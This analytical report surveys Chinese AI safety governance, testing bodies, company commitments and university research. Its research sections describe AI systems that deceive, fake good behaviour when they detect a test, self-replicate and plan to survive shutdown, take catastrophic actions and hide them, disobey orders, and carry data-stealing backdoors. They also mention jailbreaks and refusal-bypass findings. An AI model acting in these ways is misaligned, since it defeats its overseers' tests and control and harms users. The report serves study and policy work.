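A few months earlier, on 8 May 2026, the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry had issued opinions on the use and development of agents. Under these opinions, users should know about the decisions an agent makes by itself and should keep the final say, as Reuters reports in The Standard. The policy takes a graded approach, with stricter filing, testing and certification in finance, healthcare, government and the courts, according to *China's first policy framework for AI* (2026). The policy also promotes agents in 33 settings, from factories to schools.

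Reuters calls these requirements rules. The Mondaq analysis more carefully calls the text a policy document that matters for the direction it sets for regulators, and finds that the immediate legal risk comes from older law. If the shop's agent pays out money or leaks customer data, the company could face claims for breach of contract or negligence, or penalties under data protection law. A company without proper logs might also lose a dispute because it cannot prove who authorised the action.

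TC260 has begun to fill the gap with a report on agent security. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the report focuses on near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. It also includes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways to intervene, which suggests some concern with loss of control. The report proposes eight new standards and prioritises six over the next one to two years. Their topics include security testing, connections between agents, and a classification of agent applications. Concordia AI expects the first result to be a basic security framework.

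Agent safety is one of six priorities in TC260's 2026 plan for AI safety standards. Zhou Bowen chairs WG9, TC260's AI safety working group, and should know from his own laboratory's tests which requirements testers can check. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, suggests watching whether WG9 updates the plan of needed standards that TC260 drafted in January 2025. An earlier issue, *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), reported that standards plans from that period included frontier risks. The update would show which of those risks are closer to having a standard.

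The last step in this sequence is the mandatory national standard for agent safety, which China had begun drafting by mid-September 2026. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters that it would be the world's first. If TC260's proposals are a guide, it will cover identity, permissions, testing and human intervention, which would deal with the unauthorised refunds. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, warned about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, which is a harder problem. It is not yet clear whether the drafters can write a requirement for it that companies could meet and inspectors could verify.

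### Named risks and thin countermeasures

The framework's main weakness is that TC260 describes risks better than it explains what to do about them. Sheehan and Singer give the clearest example, from version 2.0, the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the dangers of open-weight models. It warned that faults in a base model could spread to everything built on it, and that criminals could train malicious versions. The proposed technical remedy was to strengthen the assessment of how such flaws spread, which does not help a developer decide when a model is too dangerous to publish.

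TC260 is more candid in version 3.0, acknowledging that developers cannot secure or repair every copy of an open model. It also criticises closed models, because outsiders can hardly audit rules that one company sets in private. The interviewer in 华侨网's text says that version 3.0 tightens the security of open-source software and names prohibited uses of downloaded models. Such prohibitions can help a court punish someone who has done harm, but they will do little to stop a person who has the weights on a private computer and doesn't care about the rules.

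Page counts give a rough measure of the imbalance. In the Chinese text of version 3.0, the chapter on risks fills about eleven pages and the chapter on technical countermeasures about six. Technical countermeasures for all the derivative risks, including escape from human control, take up roughly one page, while the appendix on agents has about nine. TC260 can clearly be specific when it knows what it wants. For agents, it could draw on decades of experience with passwords, access rights and audit logs, but nobody has comparable experience with a model that resists its operators.

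Some of the specific measures are also weaker than they look. Keeping weapons data out of training is one of the few precautions that remain after a developer publishes a model, although a skilled user can train the missing knowledge back in. It also does not stop a model from retrieving outside documents while it answers. TC260 warned in version 2.0 that terrorists could get weapons knowledge this way.

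Requiring human approval has a similar flaw. The Mondaq analysis describes a finance assistant that recommends an urgent payment based on a forged invoice. The manager trusts the assistant's explanation and approves the transfer, so the company loses the money even though it followed the rule about human approval.

Wen would answer that the balance between safety and innovation must be adjusted over time, with stricter measures where the risk proves higher. TC260 revises its framework every year, so it can leave the details to later standards, and the registration test for chatbots shows how precise those standards can be. This is a fair defence of a short framework, but it depends on someone being able to measure the risk.

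CAC officials admit that this part is incomplete. In state broadcaster CCTV's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said that China urgently needed regular professional testing to detect poisoned training data and back doors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. In the same report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described the intended system, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. Three layers are better than one if they are independent, but a model that recognises a test and hides an ability from the company may well hide it from the third parties and regulators too, unless they use different methods.

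## State-affiliated testing and company safety commitments

CAICT is a candidate for the outside verifier in this scheme. In April 2024 it launched an AI safety benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing models. CAICT works under the industry ministry rather than the CAC, so its tests are separate from registration and do not decide whether a chatbot may launch.

Jeffrey Ding reviewed three Chinese safety benchmarks in 2025 and found that CAICT updated its benchmark most regularly. In ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), he partly credits the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which brings companies into the tests. The alliance dates from 2017, and New America's *Translation* (2019) describes its members as a "who's who" of Chinese technology firms and universities. Yu Xiaohui is president of CAICT and secretary-general of the alliance. This probably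 makes it easier to recruit companies, but it also means that the institute he heads tests members of an association he helps run.

### How a company gets a certificate

CAICT opens a round of assessments with a public call for participants. Companies register their models or products, and CAICT tests them within a set period, issues certificates and publicises results. It scheduled the 2026 safety tests for June and July. For a separate assessment of AI customer service platforms, CAICT (2026) asked companies to scan a QR code and fill in an online form by 30 June. Entry is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can choose not to take part.

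The 2026 safety round has five categories, and Ding picked out a test from each:

- **Internal safety:** the safety and security of coding models.
- **Platforms:** the trustworthiness of platforms for developing large models.
- **Applications:** the safety and security of AI smartphones.
- **AI for security work:** agents that automate security tasks.
- **Infrastructure:** an "AI coding autonomy rate", apparently a measure of how much programming the AI does by itself.

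The first category is the closest to frontier safety testing as practised in London. The fourth also counts as anquan, but it measures how well AI protects other systems, and a model can be good at that without being safe itself. Certificates can easily obscure this difference. GMT8 Press' *State Grid Nanrui Ruizhi Security Large Model* (2026) reports that a power-industry model passed a CAICT assessment of more than 20 abilities, such as detecting malicious emails and attacks on websites. The article calls this an "authoritative certification". It may be authoritative, but it certifies the model's ability to protect other systems.

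CAICT keeps adding assessments. In April 2026 it began testing agent "skills", reusable packages of instructions that an agent calls on for a particular task. *China Information and Communications Research Institute initiates the first batch* (GMT8 Press, 2026) lists 15 indicators and more than 70 detailed items, including whether a skill gives the same result twice and whether its owner can control when the agent uses it.

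No results from the 2026 safety round appear to be public yet, so CAICT's 2025 tests are the best guide to its work.

### Fifteen coding models

In July 2025 CAICT released safety evaluations of 15 open-source models that write or analyse code. Nine came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. The testers tested for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and misuse, such as writing malware. They published the full results that November, and *AI Safety in China* gives the main figures.

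| Type of task | What the model does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text to code | Writes a program from a request in words | Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts; 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes |
| Code to code | Rewrites a program | Models resisted malicious rewriting 53.7% of the time |
| Code to text | Explains a program | Some errors, but less potential for misuse |

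When testers used more advanced tricks to get around the safeguards, the models refused less than 40 percent of the time. Of the 15 models, CAICT rated one's risk as "controllable", three as low, nine as medium and two as high. According to the newsletter, most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks.

These figures probably understate what a determined attacker could do, because the testers left the models' refusals in place and an attacker could train the models not to refuse. However, the models date from mid-2025, and the figures do not measure how much damage the attack code could do to a well-defended network.

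CAICT anonymised most of its results, according to ChinAI. This makes it hard for a business to find out which coding models to avoid, though the results show that coding models in general are risky.

Ding has since corrected his view that CAICT's benchmark had shrunk to little more than hallucination tests, because he had missed its coding tests. However, the coding tests do not replace the 2024 version's questions about a model's "appeal for power". Hallucination also remains a large part of CAICT's testing. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* describes another CAICT test in which all 15 models invented facts more than 10 percent of the time.

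Tests of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, have found new faults. CAICT and Ant Group jointly tested DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6 percent of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which they called a "new type of content security risk". CAICT also reports that one Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to induce it. Peking University researchers found that the prompt "The distance between two paths in a tree" made R1 reason without stopping, and that random garbled characters could do the same. An attacker could use such prompts to waste a company's computing power.

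### Where CAICT ranks loss of control

The full coding results appeared with a 58-page research report on 24 November 2025. The report accepted loss of control as a risk but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority. *AI Safety in China* names CAICT as its publisher. CAICT published a separate governance report with a very similar title in January 2026.

The November report ranks risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. Severe risks that are likely and already visible in current systems come first, though CAICT gives no examples. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority because they are likely but do less harm. Loss of control of artificial general intelligence would be extremely severe, but CAICT considers it unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. It still recommends long-term monitoring and technical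 preparation.

This method works reasonably well for ordinary product risks, where a regulator can wait for the first accidents before acting. It suits loss of control less well, because the first serious accident might be irreversible. The ranking also predates the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which by CAICT's own criteria is a reason to rank loss of control higher.

In the report, CAICT did not discuss biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, although Yu Xiaohui had publicly stressed these dangers. CAICT found that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

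### Promises through the industry alliance

In May 2019 AIIA published a draft of a voluntary "joint pledge" on self-discipline for the whole AI industry. On 24 December 2024 it launched the AI Safety Commitments, which are also voluntary but more specific, and 17 companies signed them. Concordia AI lists the start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI among the signatories, along with Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) adds Tencent, and the China Media Project mentions a subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

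The signatories promised to fund dedicated safety teams and to test their models, including by red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They also promised to protect their data and infrastructure, be more open about their work, allow outside oversight, and research frontier safety, especially for agents and robots.

CAICT asked the companies to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out their safety commitments, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for evaluation. It pointed them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks as examples. That is more follow-up than many voluntary pledges get, but the companies supplied the information themselves, and there is no penalty for breaking the commitments.

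Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared the Chinese commitments with the pledge that developers from several countries signed at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The important difference is that the Seoul signatories agreed to define the level of risk at which they would not release a model. The Chinese commitments put less weight on such thresholds, so it is harder to tell when a company has broken them. Neither pledge has worked especially well. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, found patchy compliance with the Seoul commitments around the world and judged that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them.

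At the Shanghai conference in July 2025, CAICT led the release of an expanded version with seven commitments, on behalf of the China AI Safety and Development Association. The new text, which CAICT published in Chinese and English, adds a commitment to international cooperation. Under the commitments, developers should name a person responsible for safety, test models before each release or update, and take precautions when they publish weights. They should also set "realistic" baselines for risk, but each company decides for itself what is realistic.

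Elmgren and colleagues found DeepSeek's absence from this second round notable. A reader commented under their article that this was misleading, because the new text was a plan for future work and DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was implementing the first commitments. The text partly supports the reader's objection, since it presents the promise as coming from the association's members, and the founding members are universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks rather than AI companies. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that it had lost interest in safety. CAICT said that disclosure and "test verification" would follow. Verification would be more valuable because it would check what companies say about themselves.

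### What companies did in 2026

For most of this period, companies published very little. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, in which developers published a safety report for only 3.6 percent, or about 31 releases. Several leading Chinese companies changed their practices between August and November 2026.

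Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August. The company said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark. Z.ai held back the weights because of the cybersecurity risk, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes, then carried out security reviews and released the weights in stages. A delay protects only those defenders who use it to repair flaws that the model can find.

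In October Moonshot weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro itself by removing data about cyberattacks from its training. The model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's internal hacking test, against 90.5 percent for a similar version without the precautions, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. It still did better than its predecessor. Nobody outside the company has verified these scores. Moonshot said it aims not to publish weights that extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a limit that will rise whenever a competitor releases a more dangerous model.

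A week before Moonshot's announcement, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware. Training a large model takes longer than a week, so Moonshot must have decided to filter its data before the proposal appeared, though it may have known the proposal was coming.

Tencent took a similar approach with Hy4, which it released on 4 November. It limited the model's cybersecurity training to defensive work and filtered out material including exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing, according to Sunil and Baptista's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (The Standard, 2026). Tencent's specialists also found that the model could not meaningfully help with harmful biological experiments. The same article reports that, a month earlier, Tencent disclosed that agents it was using to test other companies' models had browsed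 the web in unintended ways. Researchers said that agents linked to Tencent's cloud business had sought information from an Alibaba map service.

In October ByteDance's research unit, Seed, set up a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness, whose head, Yan Lin, reports directly to the head of Seed. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*, the department will write rules for model behaviour, build evaluations and safeguards, and work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* reports that Seed is recruiting ten researchers and has promised the team computing power comparable to its model-building teams'. The promise matters because Chinese developers complain that American chip restrictions leave them too little computing power for safety tests, as Graylin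 and colleagues heard in Shanghai.

Lianhe Zaobao also reports that Seed is the first Chinese frontier laboratory with a separate department of this kind, and that others mostly handle safety within general compliance. Yet companies had promised dedicated safety teams in December 2024. ByteDance already had a Responsible AI team, which has now moved into the new department, so a company could apparently keep the promise with a team that mainly dealt with compliance.

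The pledge probably explains only a small part of these changes. The changes came almost two years after companies signed it, by which time Chinese models had become good at hacking and officials had begun to warn about it. As late as July 2026, Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a compliance obligation rather than an independent research priority. A few months of better practice at the largest companies don't prove that the whole industry has changed, but filtering training data and delaying the release of weights both have a commercial cost, and the content rules didn't require either.

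### What a certificate can show

Some companies have also begun to seek outside checks. According to Thorbecke, DeepSeek asked an outside body to examine whether people could lose control of V4 Pro. Tencent published an 81-page system card (a report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards) for Hy4 and was the first major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks.

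A CAICT certificate shows only that a company was willing to let a technically competent state body test its product, and that one version of the product met certain requirements at the time. This is useful to a customer who wants to know whether a phone or a coding assistant has passed basic checks. The certificate offers much less assurance about a model that the developer has since updated, or about a downloaded copy that somebody has retrained. It also can't rule out dangers that the testers didn't look for.

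A state tester could also go easy on companies that its own ministry wants to succeed. The 2025 coding results are evidence against blatant favoritism, because CAICT gave most of the models poor marks and published the totals. American government testers, who have the opposite incentive, have also found weak safeguards in Chinese models. In one of their tests, a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, according to a Just Security article that called for restrictions on Chinese AI. The models and tests differed, but the agreement makes CAICT's poor marks more credible.

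The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) publishes more detail about individual models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) on 8 July. The assessment names the model, compares its abilities with those of American models and describes its performance on safeguards and security as "mixed". CAICT could do the same for any Chinese open-weight model, even if the developer does not register, because anyone can download the model.

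## University laboratories: alignment methods and tests of dangerous behaviour

University researchers can download open-weight models as easily as CAICT can, and Chinese research on frontier safety has grown quickly. *The State of AI Safety in China* put Concordia AI's count at nearly 15 papers a month. By mid-2026 the count had reached 50 to 60, according to *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), Nathan Labenz's report for the podcast The Cognitive Revolution on a two-week visit that July.

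Labenz describes this as a more than tenfold rise from "a couple of papers a month" in 2023. The rise is closer to eight- or tenfold when measured from Concordia AI's own figure of 6 for that year. He also estimates that the United States, or perhaps the whole English-speaking world, produces between 50 and a few hundred papers a month, but he got that range by asking chatbots, so it is little better than a guess.

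The 2024 count covers papers on frontier models to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. It treats AI systems for scientific research as frontier models. It includes preprints, so a paper can enter the database before peer review. The total also includes papers from companies and state-backed laboratories. ChinaTalk attributes about one paper in ten to the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

Tsinghua, Peking and Shanghai Jiao Tong each had at least two of the 11 key groups on Concordia AI's 2024 list. In 8 of the 11, a leading safety researcher had received or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference, or ranked in the top 2 percent of their field by citations. These distinctions reflect the researchers' standing in computer science more than the value of their safety work, but they show that AI safety had attracted established researchers.

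### Peking University's two scores

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), from Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University, describes the best-known Chinese alignment method. It modifies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to turn a raw language model into a polite assistant. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer. The developer then trains the assistant to give answers that the second model rates highly.

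A single score has to cover both how useful an answer is and how much harm it could do. If a user asks how to open a locked car, a detailed answer would help an owner who has lost the key, but it would also help a thief. People choosing the better of two answers will weigh usefulness against harm differently.

The Peking group asked people for two separate judgements, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. It used the first to train a reward model, R, and the second to train a cost model, C, which gives harmful answers a positive cost and harmless answers a negative one. The assistant's training then becomes a constrained problem:

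maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d

Here x is the user's prompt, y is the assistant's answer, E means the average over prompts and answers, and d is the limit on cost. Zero is a natural limit, since it separates harmful from harmless. To solve the problem, the researchers combine both parts into one expression with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which can't be negative and works as a price on harm:

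L = E[R(x, y)] − λ(E[C(x, y)] − d)

Training changes the assistant to raise L, while the algorithm keeps adjusting λ. The algorithm raises λ when the average cost is above the limit, which penalises harmful answers more heavily, and lowers it when the average cost is below the limit, which gives helpfulness more relative weight.

In a small invented example, the limit is zero and the assistant can answer the question about the car in only two ways.

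| Answer | Reward | Cost | Score if λ = 0 | Score if λ = 1 | Score if λ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 10 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 7.33 |
| Cautious | 6 | −2 | 6 | 8 | 7.33 |

When λ is 0, training favours the detailed answer, so the average cost rises towards 4 and λ increases. When λ is 1, training favours the cautious answer, so the average cost falls towards −2 and λ decreases. λ balances at two thirds, where both answers score the same. The best permitted mixture gives the detailed answer one time in three, with an average cost of zero and an average reward of 7.33. Always giving the cautious answer would bring a reward of only 6.

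One weakness is that the limit applies to the average, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones. In this example, a third of the answers are still harmful. The researchers began with a limit on every answer but relaxed it because a model is much harder to train that way. A developer can compensate with a stricter limit. Setting d to −1 would cut the share of harmful answers from one in three to one in six.

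In the group's own experiment, three rounds of this training reduced the share of answers that people judged harmful from 53.08 percent to 2.45 percent, and the model also became more helpful. The model was Alpaca-7B, which was small even in 2023, and the test questions came from the same researchers. But the practice of separating the two scores has outlasted the model, and the group has since applied it to robots.

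### Models that drift back

Yang's group then showed that aligned models tend to return towards their earlier behaviour when trained further (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024). This problem affects the group's own method as well as everyone else's. The paper, *Language Models Resist Alignment*, won a best-paper award in 2025 at ACL, the main computational linguistics conference.

In one experiment, the researchers saved copies of a model at successive stages of its alignment training. They then trained early copies on answers from later ones, and later copies on answers from earlier ones. Returning a model to an earlier stage was consistently easier than moving it to a later one. In another experiment, they trained models on different numbers of good examples, such as safe answers, and then on a much smaller number of bad ones. The models that had seen the most good examples got worse fastest,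 but their decline slowed once they were close to their original behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

The paper's explanation is that pre-training uses vastly more data than alignment. Under its simplifying assumptions, further training disturbs a model's fit to each dataset roughly in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If the pre-training dataset were 1,000 times larger than the alignment dataset, the effect of alignment would wear off about 1,000 times as fast as that of pre-training. Some of this loss may be ordinary forgetting, in which new training overwrites whatever the model learned last. The experiments also used fairly small models.

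For open-weight models, this means that somebody who retrains a downloaded copy may weaken its safeguards without intending to.

The group later applied the two-score method to robots. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The cost score now measured unsafe behaviour such as collisions. In simulated homes, their method reduced the total cost score by 83.58 percent compared with the best earlier method, and the robot completed slightly more of its tasks. Unsafe movements are probably easier to define than harmful sentences, although a simulated home contains far fewer surprises than a real one.

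The group has also worked on deception. In *Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring* (2025), Ji, Chen and colleagues trained models to check their written reasoning for deceptive plans while producing it, and rewarded them for suppressing such plans. This reduced deceptive behaviour by 43.8 percent on average. A serious objection to this approach comes from work at OpenAI the same year, in which Baker and colleagues found that a model penalised for bad intentions in its reasoning could learn to leave them out and misbehave anyway. A drop in visible deception is therefore an improvement only if hidden deception has also fallen, which is much harder to measure.

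### Tsinghua's tests of agents

Several groups at Tsinghua University work on safety. Xu Wei, vice dean of its Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, wrote *Nuclear Deployed* (2025) with co-authors including some at the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. The paper tests what agents do in simulated emergencies, such as wars and pandemics, where being helpful, avoiding harm and telling the truth conflict. The researchers ran 14,400 simulations on 12 leading models.

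According to Concordia AI's summary, many of the models chose a catastrophic action without any malicious prompt and then tried to cover it up. Models with stronger reasoning often did worse. Agents also sometimes disobeyed direct orders from a superior.

These were text simulations, and nobody would connect a chatbot to nuclear weapons in this way. A model may also treat such a scene as fiction and give it the dramatic ending typical of stories. The rates are therefore limited evidence of how models would behave in real emergencies. The link between reasoning and deception is harder to dismiss, because developers are working to make their models better at reasoning.

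Huang Minlie's group tests agents on more ordinary work. In December 2024 Zhang, Cui and colleagues published *Agent-SafetyBench*, with 2,000 test cases in 349 simulated environments. None of the 16 agents they tested scored above 60 percent for safety. The researchers attributed this to agents failing to use tools reliably and often not recognising risky actions. Adding safety instructions to the prompt did not help enough. The models are now about two years old, so the scores are out of date, but Chinese regulators took up much the same faults when OpenClaw spread in 2026.

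In 2025 the same group examined a risk to people who build on open-weight models. A hospital, for example, might download a model and train it on questions from its patients. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, showed that if the original developer had planted a back door in the model, the developer could later recover those questions from the trained version. The method recovered up to 76.3 percent of 5,000 training questions in a fairly realistic setting and 94.9 percent in an ideal one. There is no suggestion that any Chinese company has done this. But users' data can be exposed this way if they let others use the trained model, even when it runs on their own computers, which users tend to assume keeps the data safe.

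Tsinghua's Statistical AI and Learning Group specialises in robustness, or how well a model withstands deliberate attack. In 2023 it worked with the company RealAI on images altered to confuse chatbots. The images misled Google's Bard 22 percent of the time and Baidu's Ernie Bot 86 percent. *DeceptionBench* (2025), a test with a Tsinghua co-author, uses 150 scenarios from fields such as healthcare, education and business to measure whether models deceive the user.

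Safety remains a small part of Tsinghua's work on AI. In the *IIIS Academic Newsletter* (2026), which covers research at Xu's institute from January to June, safety takes up 3 of the 32 pages on AI, while large models and robotics take up 13 each. But in July 2026 the university announced the launch of the Qingzhi AI safety hub. The Cognitive Revolution reports that the hub, based at the College of AI, will host visiting researchers and pay for its students to work at similar centres abroad.

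### Fudan and self-replication

Fudan University in Shanghai is known abroad mainly for its studies of self-replication, in which an AI system makes a working copy of itself without human help. Many safety researchers treat this as a red line, because shutting down one copy may leave others running.

In *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (December 2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. They turned each model into an agent, gave it control of a computer where it could access its own weights, and told it to replicate. An attempt succeeded only if a separate copy was running at the end. Llama succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and Qwen in 9 of 10.

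With only ten attempts per model, the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, at about 24 to 76 percent for Llama and 60 to 98 percent for Qwen, so the experiment can't establish that Qwen is better at this. The results do support the main claim, because they show that both models could do it some of the time.

In the much larger follow-up, published in March 2025, Pan and colleagues tested 32 AI systems over hundreds of attempts, and 11 of the systems replicated themselves. The smallest successful models had 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer. More capable models generally did better. The researchers also reported some cases in which a system copied itself without explicit instruction, or made plans to survive when it learned that people meant to shut it down.

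The main objection is that the set-up removes the hardest parts of spreading in the real world, where a system would have to obtain its weights, find and pay for powerful computers, and stay unnoticed. The Fudan agents had their weights and a suitable machine from the start. A competent system administrator could do the remaining work in an afternoon, and it is unsurprising that a model trained on programming can do it too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models on related tasks and judged the risk minimal.

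*RepliBench*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, supports this objection. The institute divided replication into 20 kinds of task, including obtaining computing power and keeping copies running. Given ten tries, the best model had a better than even chance of success on 15 of the 20, but on only 9 when tested on the hardest version of each. Models had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running. The institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, though they were improving quickly.

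The objection is weaker for open-weight models, because an agent can download the weights instead of stealing them. An agent built on Qwen needs only a suitable computer and an internet connection to copy itself. The Fudan experiments are therefore more realistic for the open-weight models that Chinese companies publish than for the closed models of OpenAI or Anthropic, and the researchers were right to test open-weight models.

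Another objection is that the researchers told the models to replicate, so the success rates measure ability, not inclination. The cases without an explicit instruction partly answer this, but a threat of shutdown may itself prompt a model trained on a great deal of science fiction to try to escape.

Researchers have since made the experiments harder. Labenz describes a test by the American organisation Palisade Research in which an agent built on a Chinese open-weight model broke into another server and set up a copy of itself there. Concordia AI reported further Chinese papers on measuring self-replication in late 2025, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has its own tests. The early Fudan results now look less exaggerated than when they appeared, although a server that researchers have prepared for a test is still easier to enter and stay on than one with a security team.

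Fudan's later work on how models respond to safety tests may prove more useful. During routine safety tests, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) noticed that a reasoning model sometimes recognised that it was being tested and then behaved better. They then compared a range of models in *Evaluation Faking*. Reasoning models recognised tests 16 percent more often than other models. Models with a basic memory were 2.3 times as likely to recognise a test as models without one, and scored 19 percent higher on safety.

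If this holds for newer models, safety scores will become less reliable as models improve. This is a particular problem for testers such as CAICT, because a model can be exposed to questions resembling those in a standard benchmark many times before the official test. Surprise tests and observation of models in normal use would help, but both take more work and produce results that are harder to compare.

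### Shanghai Jiao Tong, Hong Kong and Xi'an

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University work on practical security and alignment. According to *AI Safety in China*, when OpenClaw spread in early 2026, they worked with CAICT and Nanjing University to disclose a vulnerability in the software and supplied a fix.

They have also worked on dangerous chemistry with the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Many questions about making a chemical are legitimate, and a model that refuses all of them is useless to a chemist. The team trained a model called LibraAlign on pairs of better and worse answers to legitimate and harmful requests. They claim that it refuses harmful requests while remaining useful, and that it does this better than leading models. CAICT's November 2025 report left out chemical and biological weapons, so university groups are filling a gap.

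Several groups study how safe and harmful behaviour differ inside models. Researchers at City University of Hong Kong worked with Harbin Institute of Technology and Microsoft to study what happens inside a model when it refuses a request. They found one main pattern of internal activity and several smaller ones linked to features such as tone and role-play. Engineers could use these findings to strengthen a model's refusals, but the team also showed that attackers could use them to bypass those refusals.

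Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory developed X-Boundary to defend against attacks spread over many messages, each of which may look innocent. The method trains a model to keep its internal representations of harmful and harmless conversations clearly apart. A team at Xi'an Jiaotong University studied models that process both images and text, and found components that respond to unsafe prompts. The team reports that a simple detector built on these components cut the success rate of attacks from 80 percent to under 5 percent, but an attacker who knows about the detector may well find a way past it.

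### Much on behaviour, less on what lies beneath it

In 2024, alignment was the most common subject in Concordia AI's database, and there was also strong work on attacks and defences. Concordia AI's *2024 in Review* counted over 40 Chinese safety evaluations by the end of that year. Agents have since become a major subject, and robots get more attention than in the West. Labenz mentions two papers by one group. The first showed how to make robot models fail with manipulated inputs, and the second, published six months later, presented a training method that made them more resistant.

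This pattern has practical causes. Qwen and other open models are free, and university groups can retrain or attack them without needing permission. A benchmark needs much less computing power than a new large model and can lead to a publication within months. Graylin and colleagues heard that even companies are short of computing power for safety tests, and universities are unlikely to have more.

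Interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, made up a small share of the papers in 2024, partly because the count excluded the small models that much of this research uses. Interpretability research has increased since. Labenz picks out two papers from March 2026, one of which deals with the gap between a model's "surface compliance" and its internal representations. He also saw a talk on work, still unpublished, on confining dangerous knowledge to separate parts of a model, which a developer could switch off or remove. If removal works, a company could publish the rest of the model without the dangerous part, which would be very useful in China, where developers publish so many weights.

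Research on how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves was also at an early stage in 2024, when Yang's group was training small models to correct larger models' answers. In March 2025 researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu tested another method, in which people judge a critique of an answer, or a critique of that critique, instead of the answer itself. People often found this easier and were more accurate. Current models were poor at criticising their own work in this way, so the method still depends heavily on people.

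The academic setting probably also affects which questions researchers ask. China has very few independent safety nonprofits, so most safety researchers are professors and students who need publications and promotion. Labenz asked a professor with many safety papers whether colleagues discussed the probability of an AI catastrophe over lunch, or had read *AI 2027*, an American scenario about a race to superintelligence. The professor said no to both and called the scenario "too political". Chinese groups still study deception and self-replication, which they can treat as technical problems, but this reluctance may discourage work that starts from a forecast about governments and companies.

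Labenz also looked for Chinese research on giving a model a good character, perhaps one based on Confucian thought, and found none. The researchers he met preferred clear rules and models that reliably accept correction. One professor told him they were all engineers and none had really studied philosophy.

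## The Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework and test results

University groups mostly study one danger at a time. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has tried to combine tests for different dangers into a single system, in which each danger has a warning level and a level at which developers should stop.

### A laboratory that builds and tests

The Shanghai government backs the laboratory, which was founded in 2020. Zhou Bowen, its director and chief scientist, previously worked at IBM and the online retailer JD.com, and also holds a post at Tsinghua. He already led the laboratory in July 2024, when he took part in a safety forum that Concordia AI held in Shanghai.

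The city and the laboratory work closely together. At the 2025 WAIC, the laboratory organised the plenary session on scientific frontiers with the government of Xuhui, a district of Shanghai. *AI Safety in China* lists a vice-minister of science and a vice-mayor among the speakers. The session was mostly about building AI and using it in science, but Zhou also announced a set of safety projects in his keynote.

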